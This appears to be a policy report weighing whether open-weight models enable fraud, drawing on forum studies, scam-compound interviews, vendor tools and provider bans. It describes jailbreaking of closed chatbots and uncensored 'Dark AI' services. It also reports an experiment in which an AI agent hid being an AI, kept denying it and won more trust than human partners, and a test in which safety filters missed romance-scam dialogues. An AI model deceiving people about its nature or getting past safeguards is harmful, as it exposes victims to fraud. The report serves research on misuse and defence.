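The true share is almost certainly higher. The FBI warns, in discussing investment scams, that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. Victims mentioned AI in 135 of the 24,768 complaints they made to the FBI about business email compromise in 2025, or 0.5%, far below the 14% of attacks in which Barracuda's detectors found AI-written text. Victims probably notice a cloned voice more often than an AI-written email, since they eventually learn that the real executive was never on the phone, but they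 still can't tell a clone from a good mimic.

A single loss the size of Arup's would have nearly doubled the FBI's figure for AI in business email compromise, so a year with few recorded cases is weak evidence that the next year will be the same.

### Whether openness matters more here than in text

The most persuasive argument that restricting open voice models would reduce fraud is that a closed voice service can check whether the speaker has agreed to be cloned. It can do this without knowing what the customer will do with the clone. In principle, it could stop a fraud that a text service would never recognise, since a text service can't tell a fraudster's friendly message from an innocent one. Fraudsters who use an open model avoid the consent check completely.

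Personalisation supports the same conclusion. Unlike a phishing email, which needs only a plausible sender, impersonation fraud needs the likeness of a particular person. So do the sexual images for which Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk.

However, most of the voice companies that Consumer Reports tested did not use the control that a closed service has over its users. A scammer without open models could have used one of those companies, gone to a vendor such as Haotian, or followed the old script, in which a stranger sobs on the phone. The Arup fraud needed only a recording, which the fraudsters could take as long as they liked to prepare, and models already in circulation can clone speech for free. Recorded losses do not suggest that synthetic media accounts for more than a small part of fraud, even allowing for many missed cases.

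On present evidence, the second argument is stronger for recorded voices, where free and paid substitutes are both plentiful. Live impersonation is less settled. Scammers pay Haotian thousands of dollars for it, which suggests that a good free alternative is still hard to use. A free program that combined a live face-swap with a matching live voice, and that a beginner could install, would replace the paid support those customers now need. Withholding such a program could therefore keep live impersonation somewhat harder, provided that vendors did not offer the same package cheaply.

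## What members of cybercrime forums say about using AI

Case records rarely include which model a fraudster used, but offenders discuss their tools on online forums. In the largest study of these discussions, people who used AI mostly used the same commercial chatbots as everyone else. Many complained about the chatbots' safeguards, and they had a low opinion of the open models they could run themselves. Most of these complaints date from 2024 and 2025, so they may not apply to open models in late 2026.

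### Which threads the researchers read

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) uses CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. Some of the forums cover cybercrime in general, and others specialise in subjects such as romance scams, stolen accounts or "passive income". The paper covers the 97,895 threads that matched a search for words such as "AI", "GPT" and "prompt" and began between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 10 December 2025.

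The researchers closely read 3,203 threads from a collection of 100 million posts, although the University of Strathclyde announced the study as an analysis of 100 million posts. One researcher also went through more than 20,000 further discussions. They drew 600 of the 3,203 threads at random, spread across dates, forums and topics. An AI model picked the other 2,603 because they seemed to concern AI-assisted programming, so about four in five of these threads lean towards coding rather than fraud. Hughes and colleagues warn that the model's selection alone would have been misleading, because it missed uses that were more common and that appeared in the random threads.

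### "Dark AI" services

Hughes and colleagues use the name "Dark AI" for chatbots that sellers advertise to criminals as free of safeguards. WormGPT is the best-known example. Forum members were very curious about them, and asked for free access, posted conversations in which the chatbot discussed illegal subjects, and speculated about the future of hacking. But the researchers found no significant evidence that anyone had used these chatbots successfully, either to learn or to build working tools. Interest has declined since early 2024, as members turned to jailbreaking mainstream models.

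The apparent developers of one such product withdrew it and posted an explanation in 2024. They called it "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and wrote that anyone could get the same or better results by jailbreaking ChatGPT itself. The product ran on GPT-J 6B, a six-billion-parameter open-weight model from 2021. By their account, then, using this open model gave buyers no advantage over jailbreaking a closed one. They were complaining about press coverage at the time, which gave them a reason to play the product down.

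*Malla*, a study by researchers at Indiana University, had already examined which models such products ran on in 2023. The researchers found 14 services for sale on underground markets and 198 public projects on Poe and FlowGPT, two websites where people can build chatbots on existing models. They identified the underlying models from source code, network traffic and the websites' pages. For three services, they trained a classifier to recognise the output of different models.

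| Underlying model | Weights | Services for sale | Public projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-3.5 | Closed | 3 | 174 |
| OpenAI Davinci-002 and Davinci-003 | Closed | 3 | 0 |
| OpenAI GPT-4 | Closed | 0 | 6 |
| Anthropic Claude (two versions) | Closed | 0 | 16 |
| Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored | Open | 1 | 0 |
| Pygmalion-13B | Open | 0 | 2 |
| Not identified | Unknown | 7 | 0 |

Only three of the 205 products with a known model used open weights. That share probably understates the use of open models elsewhere, because Poe and FlowGPT decide which models their users can build on. The services whose models are unknown include WormGPT and FraudGPT. The researchers paid for both and received nothing, and other buyers reported the same.

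Three services in the table depended on OpenAI's Davinci models, which were closed but had so few safeguards that the researchers classed them as uncensored. These services stopped working when OpenAI retired the models on 4 January 2024, while FreedomGPT, which used an open model, was still available in March. Retiring a closed model can shut down a criminal product within a day, although buyers could have moved to another service.

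These products also did little to improve phishing. The researchers showed 83 people a mix of genuine emails, emails from the criminal chatbots and phishing emails from before GPT-3.5. Participants recognised 78% of the chatbots' emails as phishing, compared with 69% of the older ones. For fake websites, the figures were 73% and 58%. Participants saw no sender addresses or links, which normally help people spot fraud, but this was true for both the chatbots' emails and the older ones. A fraudster in 2023 would probably have done better with an old template than by paying for one of these services.

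### Which tools members used, and for what

The second study that Hughes and colleagues build on, *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, is more recent and covers more exclusive forums. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) analysed 163 threads from 21 forums between January and July 2025, and 61 of the threads dealt with legally available AI tools. ChatGPT came up in 32 of those, DeepSeek in 17, Claude in 12, Grok in 11, and Llama and Gemini in six each. We can't tell from the DeepSeek count how many people ran an open model, because the company offers a chat service as well as downloadable weights.

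Hughes and colleagues likewise found that most members who adopted AI used mainstream products. Members often wanted help that was innocent in itself, such as an explanation of an error message or text for a website, so they did not need a jailbreak. The forum evidence therefore suggests that the share of income ordinary offenders earned with open models (*a* in D = a × u) was small up to the end of 2025.

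AI did not seem to bring many newcomers into crime. Experienced programmers saved some time, but beginners could not find or fix the mistakes in AI-written code, and most did better with ready-made scripts. This matters because restricting open models would most affect people who would give up without them. However, the evidence is mainly about programming. Writing a message to a stranger takes much less technical knowledge, so beginners may find AI more useful for fraud than for hacking.

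The clearest gains came in schemes that earn very little per attempt and were already partly automated. Members used chatbots to fill websites that earn advertising money, write e-books for sale, and make social media bots behave more like people. These schemes, not all of which are fraud, often brought in only a few hundred dollars a week and still needed a lot of manual editing.

Romance fraud was the main exception. Some members who ran romance scams, or sold sexual chats under a false identity, used AI to handle more conversations at once. Others used it to make a few valuable conversations more convincing. In early 2025, one claimed to answer messages in a cloned voice and, rarely, to appear on a live deepfake call. Another had seen people give a locally run model a profile, photos and videos and leave it to answer messages alone, but thought a complicated question would expose it.

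Members also complained that automation was spoiling the market. They believed that people had become more suspicious of generated messages and that some potential victims now turned to chatbots for romance, which made conversations with a real person more valuable. The earlier example of cheap automated replies assumed that the share of people who pay stays the same. If that share falls as more scammers automate, each of them gains less from AI than a single early user would.

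Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion of using AI for the logistics of crime, such as running servers or cashing out. An independent count supports this. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) searched nine fraud-related communities on Dread, a dark web forum, for 32 AI terms, using data from February 2018 to January 2026.

| Subject of the communities | Posts and comments | Those with an AI term | Share |
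|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tools | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Stolen card data | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Fraud techniques | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Forged identity documents | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Attacks on banks | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Laundering and cash-out | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

The low figure for cash-out fits the crime script, in which that step depends on money mules. But the totals certainly undercount AI use in general. The search terms included Llama but not DeepSeek, the second most frequent name in the threads that Dupont and colleagues studied. Nearly five years of the data also predate ChatGPT, and someone who uses a chatbot to tidy a message has no reason to mention it.

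### Jailbreaks that expire and models that never change

Members had some early success jailbreaking commercial chatbots, but frustration was widespread after late 2024. Hughes and colleagues report that working jailbreaks became hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. Members then began to share jailbreaks for offline open models.

The company behind a closed model can block a jailbreak for all its users at once. Nobody can do this to a copy on someone's own computer, so a jailbreak that works on that copy will keep working, but the copy won't improve either. Forum members described offline models as slower and much lower in quality, and said they need powerful hardware.

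Dupont and colleagues found the same mixture of attraction and disappointment. Some members liked that open models had fewer restrictions and that nobody could monitor their use. But in June 2025 a member of XSS, a forum that vets its users, told others to stop recommending local models, saying these would never give "even 1% of the speed, power and depth" of commercial ones. On Dread, someone asked how long it would take to train a model for writing malware on one RTX 4090, a high-end gaming graphics card. Others answered that it would take months or years and that the result would still be imperfect.

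Hughes and colleagues read these complaints as "compelling evidence" that safeguards work. They argue that determined offenders can get past any one safeguard, but have to keep finding new methods or settle for tools they consider worse. Either way, offenders lose time and struggle to build a large, stable operation on a closed model. Hughes and colleagues make this argument mainly about beginners and high-volume crime, and accept that safeguards cannot stop motivated attackers.

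The argument also implies that fraudsters can fall back on open models, which limits how much the safeguards on closed models can hinder them. As an invented example, suppose a fraudster earns £100 a day with an unrestricted closed model and £80 with an offline open one. If finding new jailbreaks costs £10 a day, the fraudster stays with the closed model and earns £90. If better safeguards raise that cost to £40, the fraudster switches to the open model, so the safeguards reduce the fraudster's earnings by £20 a day instead of £40. A new open model that earned the fraudster £95 a day would cut that loss to £5. Withholding it would keep the loss at £20 for as long as no other developer published something similar.

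Strong safeguards on closed models therefore achieve little if free open models are nearly as good. Restricting open models also achieves little if closed models assist with fraud, and, as with voice cloning, some did. In April 2025 a Dread member reported that Grok 3, which xAI then offered only through its own services, would supply a fraud method on request.

Jailbreaks may also have expired so quickly because companies can read public forums, which makes methods posted there the most likely to stop working. Offenders who keep a method to themselves may use it for much longer and have no reason to complain. The threads therefore show that safeguards hindered members who relied on shared methods, who were probably the less skilled ones, but not how much fraud this prevented.

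### Whether offline models are still the weaker choice

Hughes and colleagues later extended their data to 10 July 2026, for a total of 175,290 threads. Commercial chatbots seem to have become even more dominant. Members widely adopted Claude for programming from January 2026, and scammers began to sell fake access to it. Jailbreaking remained a major concern, and the methods had become more elaborate because the companies' countermeasures were fairly successful.

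The account of 2026 does not mention offline open models, but this is weak evidence that members had lost interest in them. The researchers read only 575 threads for this update, and an AI model chose 548 of those. If the model again favoured threads about programming, it could easily have missed threads by fraudsters who run a local chatbot to write messages.

The complaint about quality is probably out of date, at least for fraud. Members mostly judged offline models on writing code, where a small mistake can make the result useless. Open models were the most successful in both of the simulated scams from late 2026, so it is hard to argue that they still write too poorly for fraud.

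Hardware is more of an obstacle, though less than it was. Qwen3.8-27B, the smallest open model whose size is clear in Squire's furniture test, has 27 billion parameters, and most of its buyers paid. Its weights take up about 13.5 gigabytes when stored at four bits per parameter, a common way to shrink a model that reduces its quality somewhat. The RTX 4090 in the Dread discussion has 24 gigabytes of memory, so someone with that card could run the model at home. The largest open models still need a server.

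Whether a model is fast enough also depends on the task. Hughes and colleagues used an offline open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, to sort their 97,895 threads. It took four days, about 17 threads a minute. That would be fast enough for a romance scammer who sends a few hundred short messages a day. The model almost always chose the wrong detailed category, and many forum members also complained about quality.

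### Who is missing from the forums

Anyone can join most of the forums in CrimeBB, so the study provides little evidence about closed groups and large criminal organisations. Hughes and colleagues suspect that only more professional operations use deepfakes in commercial fraud, because forum members mostly discussed it as news. Scam compounds, which employ many people and have money for equipment, could make quite different choices about using AI.

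Dupont and colleagues fill part of this gap, since 73 of their 163 threads came from XSS and Exploit.in, which admit members by invitation or after vetting. They judged that participants showed high technical expertise in about a third of the conversations. Doubts about local models appeared there too, so they do not come only from beginners. The sample is small, however, and some participants may have been security analysts posing as criminals.

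Successful users may also keep quiet. Hughes and colleagues reply that a real breakthrough would have produced a visible market in tools, guides and services, as earlier innovations did, and that members gain status by showing off methods that work. This argument works well for hacking tools, which people can package and sell, but less well for fraud. Someone who has found a good way to write to victims with a downloaded model has little to sell, and would create competitors by explaining it.

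Some forum members do offer fraud services that use AI. In May 2025, a seller on Exploit.in advertised software that would phone victims in several languages and talk them into giving up security codes. In April, a developer on Dread claimed to be adapting a model on a rented server to make similar calls, and planned to release it free. This suggests the model has open weights, though the post does not name it. Neither post shows that anyone lost money. Forum talk is only loosely connected to the amount of crime, so a lack of posts would not rule out losses.

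### Prices as a gauge of safeguards

Prices could provide firmer evidence than opinions. Hughes and colleagues found a 2023 advertisement for fake nude images of real women, at $1 for one or $75 for 90. They reasoned that people would not pay for such images if they could easily make them themselves, so the safeguards on ordinary image generators must have been creating some difficulty. They suggest that researchers could track such prices over time to see whether safeguards are working. If a freely available tool began making the same images on request, the price should fall sharply.

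The same method could test a release restriction. If a new open model makes a criminal service easier to provide, the service's price should fall after the release and stay down. If the price doesn't move, either the model added little or sellers could already do the work another way. For fraud, the prices Haotian AI charges for live face-swapping might be the most informative. A steep fall would suggest that beginners no longer needed its help.

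Prices also change when computing gets cheaper, competitors appear or demand shifts, so a falling price doesn't necessarily mean weaker safeguards. Comparing an illegal service with a similar legal one would remove some of these effects. Suppose an ordinary generated image costs 5 cents and an illegal one costs $1, or 20 times as much. If the prices later fell to 1 cent and 20 cents, the ratio would be the same, and the fall would probably reflect cheaper computing.

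Prices and sales of criminal chatbots are poor evidence of how much they help fraudsters. WormGPT cost €109 a month and took in about $28,000 in just under two months, but some buyers received nothing. *Malla* found no clear link between a service's price and how well it worked. Prices in this market partly reflect advertising and the chance of being cheated.

In June 2025 a seller on Exploit.in offered Google accounts with a $250-a-month AI subscription for $80 each. Buyers still had to deal with Google's safeguards, so the discount shows only how easily the seller could get accounts.

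The price of setting up an offline model would be more relevant to open releases. In May 2025 someone on Dread offered $120 an hour for help installing AI models that would answer illegal questions without going through a website. A single offer can't establish a going rate, but it shows that at least one person found free weights hard to use without paid help. If such offers became rarer or lower while people kept using offline models, that would suggest that setting them up took less skill than before.

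## Romance-baiting compounds and the models they chose

Large criminal organisations rarely discuss their tools on open forums, but people who have worked for them describe much the same choice that forum members made. Workers in Southeast Asia's scam compounds used ChatGPT every day. These compounds are guarded sites, sometimes converted casinos or apartment blocks, that house scam companies and their workers, many of them trafficked and held by force. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that such scams cost victims between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion in 2025, according to ABC News' *Cambodia claims it has wiped out online scam compounds* (2026). The compounds' choice of tools therefore probably matters much more to victims than that of forum members.

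*Love, Lies, and Language Models* gives the fullest account, based on interviews with 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors. The other 30 held more senior or specialised positions, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist. The researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, so the sample leans towards people who got out and found help rather than bosses still in business.

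### Three stages and a division of 300 people

The researchers divide romance-baiting into three stages, which they call Hook, Line and Sinker:

1. First contact (Hook). Workers message large numbers of strangers, often with a text that seems to have reached the wrong number, or from a dating profile set up with a bought identity. They ask about work, family and investments, and drop people who have little money, reply rarely or keep raising doubts. They move the rest to an encrypted app, out of reach of the dating site's moderators.
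2. Building trust (Line). For weeks or months, a worker writes to the target every day as a wealthy, attractive admirer, and gradually mentions success with investments.
3. Taking the money (Sinker). Senior staff bring the target onto a fake investment site, show invented profits and often allow a small withdrawal. They then press for larger sums. When the target tries to take the money out, they invent fees or freeze the account.

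Most targets never get past the first stage. The trafficked worker who chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift smuggled out records showing that he targeted about 50,000 people in a month, according to *US tech powers global scam industry* (2026), an Associated Press investigation carried by the Altoona Mirror. That is roughly 1,700 new people a day, so nearly all of them can have received only a message or two.

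The researchers reconstructed the staffing of one division of about 300 people in Myanmar from insiders' accounts, floor plans drawn by trafficked workers, and figures confirmed by its personnel staff. About 260 of the staff (87%) worked on first contact and building trust. The other 40 or so took the money, laundered the proceeds, managed the division and ran the technology. The 87% figure comes from one workplace, although 127 of the 145 insiders reported a similar handover from junior to senior staff.

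Senior staff kept the last stage for themselves because it is short and a mistake can waste weeks of work. They have to improvise, notice changes in the victim's mood and answer objections immediately, while operating the fake investment site and moving the money. Insiders consistently described these tasks as too important to hand to software. The researchers expect people to keep doing them even if models take over the earlier stages.

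### The models that insiders named

From late 2024 the researchers also asked insiders about AI, and all 34 who answered reported using ChatGPT daily. Thirty reached it through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location. Workers learned a standard routine of copying text between the chat with the victim and ChatGPT. They used it to polish drafts in a particular style, to translate, and to write replies based on the conversation so far. One insider, who spoke no English, preferred it to Google Translate because it could write in different emotional tones.

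More ambitious uses were less common. Fewer than 35% of the 34 described managers handing out prompts that had worked well, models writing the opening messages, or trials in which one worker ran several AI-written chats at once. None described a scam that software ran from start to finish. Insurance Journal's *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025) reports the account of Okindo, a former compound worker who used ChatGPT to improvise new approaches, some of which worked well enough to take more money from people already defrauded.

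Bosses strictly forbade Chinese models because they feared surveillance by the Chinese government. That fear is a good reason to avoid a Chinese company's chat service, but its open-weight models can run offline, so it is a weak reason to avoid those. It should even have made local open models attractive. Instead the bosses chose OpenAI, an American company whose service keeps logs, which suggests that they worried much less about OpenAI than about the Chinese police.

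Insiders also said that cost was the main obstacle to full automation, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than using a closed model through its application programming interface (API). An API lets software send requests directly to the model, and developers usually charge for it by the amount of text.

For written messages, these groups needed little more than a VPN to get around the access restrictions on a closed model, so an open model added little value in 2024 and 2025. In the formula D = a × u, the share of income that compounds earned with open text models (a) was probably close to zero.

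This conclusion rests on accounts from 34 people, some of whom may have worked for the same companies. Junior workers know which tools their bosses gave them, but not what the software teams were testing, and some may say "ChatGPT" for any chatbot. The conclusion also does not extend to video. At least three quarters of the 34 described synthetic faces or voices as a routine part of the work, usually a face-swap for a short video call. One worker said his whole team used one laptop for such calls, so that several men could share one persona. The researchers do not name the face-swapping software, so open code may well have mattered more in video.

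### Models built into the compounds' software

Software vendors gave compounds a wider choice of models than the interviews suggest. *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026), written for the Washington non-profit C4ADS, examines tools that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines had used. KT Smart Translation connects to 14 social media platforms and translates messages with four services, including ChatGPT. It also has a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 that helps a scammer play a role, such as an industry specialist, and another that runs on Google's Gemini. SCRM Champion, which gathers a scammer's conversations from 15 platforms on one screen, uses OpenAI's models to suggest or send replies.

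The exception is CloudSeven, a program that lets bosses watch workers' screens and produces reports on their behaviour. Its code can connect to more than 20 models and providers, including Claude, Gemini and OpenAI as well as DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama, whose developers publish weights. A customer who lost access to one could easily switch to another. The list includes several Chinese models, so either some of the vendor's customers did not share the fear of surveillance or the vendor added every model it could. Di Girolamo could not determine which models customers used, and the program monitors workers rather than writing to victims.

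The Associated Press investigation, which drew on the same research, found that vendors had built these tools mainly on ChatGPT and Gemini. Scammers who bought them took in tens of millions of dollars, according to an analysis of cryptocurrency payments. That sum is everything they earned, so it does not measure how much the AI added.

Both kinds of evidence therefore suggest that the compounds used closed models for writing and translation, though at least one software vendor had already connected open alternatives.

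### Seven days with a hidden AI partner

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* then tested whether software could do the trust-building stage alone. The researchers told volunteers, mostly from a university community, that the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a person from the university with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was an AI agent, which the researchers did not disclose to the volunteers. Of the 32 who started, 22 finished and ten withdrew for reasons unrelated to the study.

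Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the agent's messages, and GPT-4o summarised each day's conversation for the agent's memory. Other software split long messages into short bursts, added typing errors and delays, and restarted the conversation after a silence. Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on scammers' playbooks. On the fourth day, for example, the AI partner tried to win sympathy by claiming to have a fever and writing only short messages. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

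| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Installed the app | 46% for the AI partner, 18% for the human |
| Overall trust | Higher for the AI (p = 0.007) |
| Emotional trust | Higher for the AI (p = 0.004) |
| Sense of connection | Higher for the AI (p = 0.020) |
| Reliability | No clear difference (p = 0.076) |
| Trust in online communication | No clear difference (p = 0.085) |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two partners were really equal. The researchers give none for the app, which the percentages suggest about ten people installed for the AI and four for the human. Every volunteer had both partners, so the p-value depends on how many people installed the app for both. An exact test for paired answers gives a p-value of about 0.03 if all four who installed it for the human also did so for the AI, and about 0.18 if none of them did. With anything less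 than complete overlap, the p-value would be above the usual limit of 0.05. The evidence that the AI won more trust is therefore stronger than the evidence that it got more people to act.

The human partner also recommended a puzzle app, while the AI partner asked for a review of a productivity app that it claimed to have helped improve. Some volunteers may have installed the AI's app as a favour to a friend. The human partners lacked the months of practice and the fear of punishment that compound workers have, and the researchers accept that real scammers would probably do better. The volunteers had also agreed to keep chatting, whereas a real target can stop replying at any time.

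After the trust survey, the researchers told the 22 volunteers that one partner was an AI, and 20 picked the right one. The researchers attribute this to hindsight, since several volunteers had earlier accepted the agent's denials. Some may also have put aside suspicions because the conversation was pleasant. The agent kept most volunteers talking and received between 70% and 80% of all their messages.

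Both models in the agent were closed, so the experiment compares AI with briefly trained people but doesn't show whether open models help scammers more than closed ones. If anything, it shows that closed models were already a good alternative. The agent's models, from early 2025, kept up a false identity for a week, and a single sentence in their instructions stopped them admitting that they were AI. In a separate check, the researchers asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 five direct questions, such as whether they were bots, 20 times each. All 300 answers kept up the pretence of being human.

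### Why filters missed the conversations

A closed provider could still have an advantage if it detected such conversations. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write 250 romance-baiting dialogues, each covering seven days of first contact and trust-building. Experts on these scams reviewed 40% of the dialogues. The researchers ran every message through three filters available to developers: OpenAI's Moderation API, Google's Perspective and Meta's Llama Guard 3. They also tested two other kinds of scam and ordinary chats for comparison.

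| Dialogues (250 of each) | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Overpayment scam in online shopping | 75.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The table gives the share of dialogues in which a filter flagged at least one message. The researchers inspected the flagged romance-baiting dialogues and found that every flag was a mistake, so they report a detection rate of 0.0%. For example, OpenAI's filter had classed a friendly remark about the other person's awkwardness as harassment.

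OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of the dialogues, a much higher share than for ordinary chats. This may be a weak signal, but the length of the dialogues could also explain it. Each had between 210 and 350 turns, and one flagged message marked the whole dialogue. If the filter wrongly flagged one in every 1,400 messages, it would flag about 18% of dialogues with 280 messages.

Llama Guard did well on the tax and shopping scams because they contain threats or requests for money. Romance-baiting contains neither until senior staff take over, and by then the model may have no part in the conversation. The filters judge one message at a time, so the researchers propose software that checks a whole relationship for signs such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of investments. An offender who runs an open model can leave out any filter, but leaving out these three would gain him almost nothing.

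The dialogues were synthetic because the researchers could not ethically send real victims' messages to outside companies. The test also covered only automatic filters, not the investigators companies employ, who can look at everything an account does.

### Bans in Poipet and elsewhere

OpenAI has repeatedly found such networks. Its report *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes one that very likely operated in or around Poipet, a Cambodian city on the Thai border. The network ran investment, romance and gambling scams, and posed as police to demand payment of invented fines. It used ChatGPT to create false personas, to write and translate messages, and to make images of forged passports, legal notices and trading screens.

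Staff also used ChatGPT for office work, including recording workers' debts, fines and salary deductions, translating discussions of visas, and making advertisements for "chatter" jobs that promised flights and meals. Some conversations included references to apparent detention and attempts to escape. By the scammers' own account, the network may have interacted with hundreds of targets, and individual victims lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify the losses.

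OpenAI banned the accounts, shared information with other companies and the authorities, and took steps to make it harder for the network to return. The company does not report whether the network switched to another model, closed or open, or whether the scams stopped, so it is unclear how much the ban reduced the network's income.

Earlier bans did not keep compounds as a whole away from ChatGPT. OpenAI announced action against a romance-baiting network in Cambodia in February 2025. That October, its *Scam operations* (2025) described bans on networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. Two more Cambodian operations followed in February 2026. These may have been different groups or some of the same people with new accounts.

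OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that the groups it banned were adding AI to their existing routines instead of building new ones around it, and that more of them seemed to use several models. A compound that loses ChatGPT would therefore probably still have its scripts, workers and victims, and may already have another chatbot.

The clearest case of someone carrying on without ChatGPT comes from outside fraud. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead. The wider effort also ran models, especially Chinese ones, on its own computers. It had at least hundreds of staff, so it could do things that a small gang could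 not. But large scam organisations also have software teams and AI specialists, and could probably make the same switch.

A company can see an account's other activity and ban the account, which no one could do with an open model. Some users in one of the Cambodian operations asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". After the Associated Press shared its findings, OpenAI identified and banned three more accounts.

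### Falling prices and raided compounds

The insiders said in 2024 or 2025 that trafficked labour was cheaper than an API, but at least one network has since chosen to pay for automation. In an operation that OpenAI calls "Date Bait", scammers in Cambodia advertised a dating service to young Indonesian men. A chatbot, running on OpenAI's models through paid API access, played a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men to Telegram, where a mix of staff and automated replies continued the conversation. A human scammer using ChatGPT then posed as a "mentor" and pressed them to pay for a series of invented tasks.

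The scammers' messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not confirm this. The handover to a mentor matches what the insiders described. OpenAI also judged that targeted advertising drew people in more than the AI-written text did. Even here, where software did much of the early work, the choice of model probably did not determine how many victims the scammers found.

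Police raids could make automation more attractive by raising the cost and risk of keeping hundreds of people in one building, but it is hard to tell how much they have done so. In late August 2026 Cambodia claimed to have eliminated large-scale scam operations. According to ABC News, officials said they had investigated 793 suspected locations, raided 624 sites and deported 58,266 foreigners since July 2025. Mark Taylor, a former head of an anti-trafficking programme in the country, called confidence in the claim "severely misplaced". However, the anti-trafficking charity Blue Dragon reported a drastic fall in calls from trafficked people, which suggests that some compounds had closed.

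Later official figures do not fit the earlier ones. Xinhua's *972 sites raided, 23,760 foreigners deported in Cambodia's anti-scam operations* (2026) covers a longer period, July 2025 to October 2026, but reports less than half as many deportations. Officials may have counted different groups of people. CNA's *Cambodia to target scam 'masterminds' as critics question crackdown's effectiveness* (2026) notes that Cambodia has not published a full list of the raided sites, so outsiders cannot check.

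Some scam operations have moved or split up. Satellite images show at least 25 new compounds in Myanmar since a crackdown near the Thai border in autumn 2025, the Associated Press found. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, reported in November 2026 that networks were shifting to smaller operations. It warned against taking the decline of very large compounds as a sign that the networks or their income were shrinking, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Scam Networks Shift To Smaller Operations* (2026). A team of ten cannot carry on thousands of conversations by hand, so software is more useful to it than to a compound with 260 junior workers.

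Whether that software would be an open model depends on the price of the alternatives. The table shows invented costs of keeping up a conversation with one target for one day. We assume that a worker handles 100 targets in a $25 shift, which comes to 25 cents per target, and that all three methods work equally well.

| Situation | Worker | Closed model | Open model | Saving from the open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
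| Starting point | 25c | 40c | 10c | 15c |
| Raids make labour dearer | 35c | 40c | 10c | 25c |
| Closed model gets cheaper, no raids | 25c | 20c | 10c | 10c |
| Closed model gets cheaper, with raids | 35c | 20c | 10c | 10c |
| The same, but bans add to the closed model's cost | 35c | 30c | 10c | 20c |

An open model saves a compound the difference between its cost and that of the cheaper alternative, either a worker or a closed model. At the starting point, the cheaper alternative is a worker, as the insiders said, so raids increase the saving. Once a closed model costs less than a worker, raids no longer affect the saving. Bans then matter more, because each one adds the cost of new accounts and interrupted conversations to using the closed model.

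Open models may therefore have helped these compounds little in 2024 and 2025 but may help them more later, especially if governments keep up the raids and companies get better at spotting scam accounts. The target receives the same messages in every row of the table, though, so restricting open models would mainly raise the scammers' costs.

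## Earlier attempts to cut offenders off from their tools

No one appears to have published a study that measures fraud before and after a developer restricted a model. The closest evidence comes from earlier attempts to take away something that offenders relied on. In the 1990s American phone companies stopped mobile phone cloning, and in 1971 Swedish banks and shops made stolen cheques much harder to spend. Police forces have repeatedly closed websites that sell attacks on other people's internet connections, but the number of attacks recovered within weeks.

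The phone and cheque measures worked at the point where someone had to accept the offender's fake. The police instead tried to cut off the supply of tools, which is closer to what a developer does by withholding a model.

### Cloned phones in the United States

Mobile phones in the early 1990s identified themselves to the network by sending numbers, and criminals programmed other people's numbers into their own phones. In a variant called "tumbling", the phone switched at random between illegally obtained numbers. This worked best outside the area that had issued the numbers. By 1995 these frauds were costing the industry about $800 million a year.

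Clarke, Kemper and Wyckoff report in *Controlling Cell Phone Fraud in the US* that phone companies' technical countermeasures had almost eliminated cell phone fraud by the end of the 1990s. They saw little sign that offenders had moved to other kinds of phone fraud, and judged the measures highly cost-effective. The frauds had also encouraged the theft of phones for cloning and made drug dealing easier, so ending them probably reduced other crime too. This is a case study, not a controlled trial, but chance is unlikely to explain so steep a fall.

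A phone's identifying number could be copied as easily as a computer file, but the copy was useful only while a network accepted it, and the phone companies ran the networks.

### Stolen cheques in Sweden

Swedes began to pay widely by cheque in the 1960s, and reported cheque crimes rose from about 10,000 in 1965 to 39,337 in 1970. Knutsson and Kuhlhorn (1981), in *Macro-measures against Crime*, trace the problem to a bank guarantee. Banks repaid shops for bad cheques of less than 300 kronor, even if the shop had not asked for identification. Shops therefore had no reason to check who was paying, and offenders usually wrote stolen cheques for less than that amount.

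The number of crimes kept rising even though the police cleared up more than half of the cases and courts punished most of the active forgers. The police asked banks and retailers to end the guarantee and require identification. Both were reluctant, and the banks proposed information campaigns instead, but they agreed in 1970 and the new rules took effect on 1 July 1971. Reported crimes fell to 7,315 in 1972 and 4,926 in 1973, and stayed below a quarter of the 1970 level until at least 1978.

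The police counted every cheque as a separate crime, so one stolen chequebook could produce many crimes, and the number of offenders may have fallen less steeply than the number of crimes. Shops also almost stopped taking cheques in the first few years, so part of the fall came from a change that made it harder for honest customers to pay by cheque.

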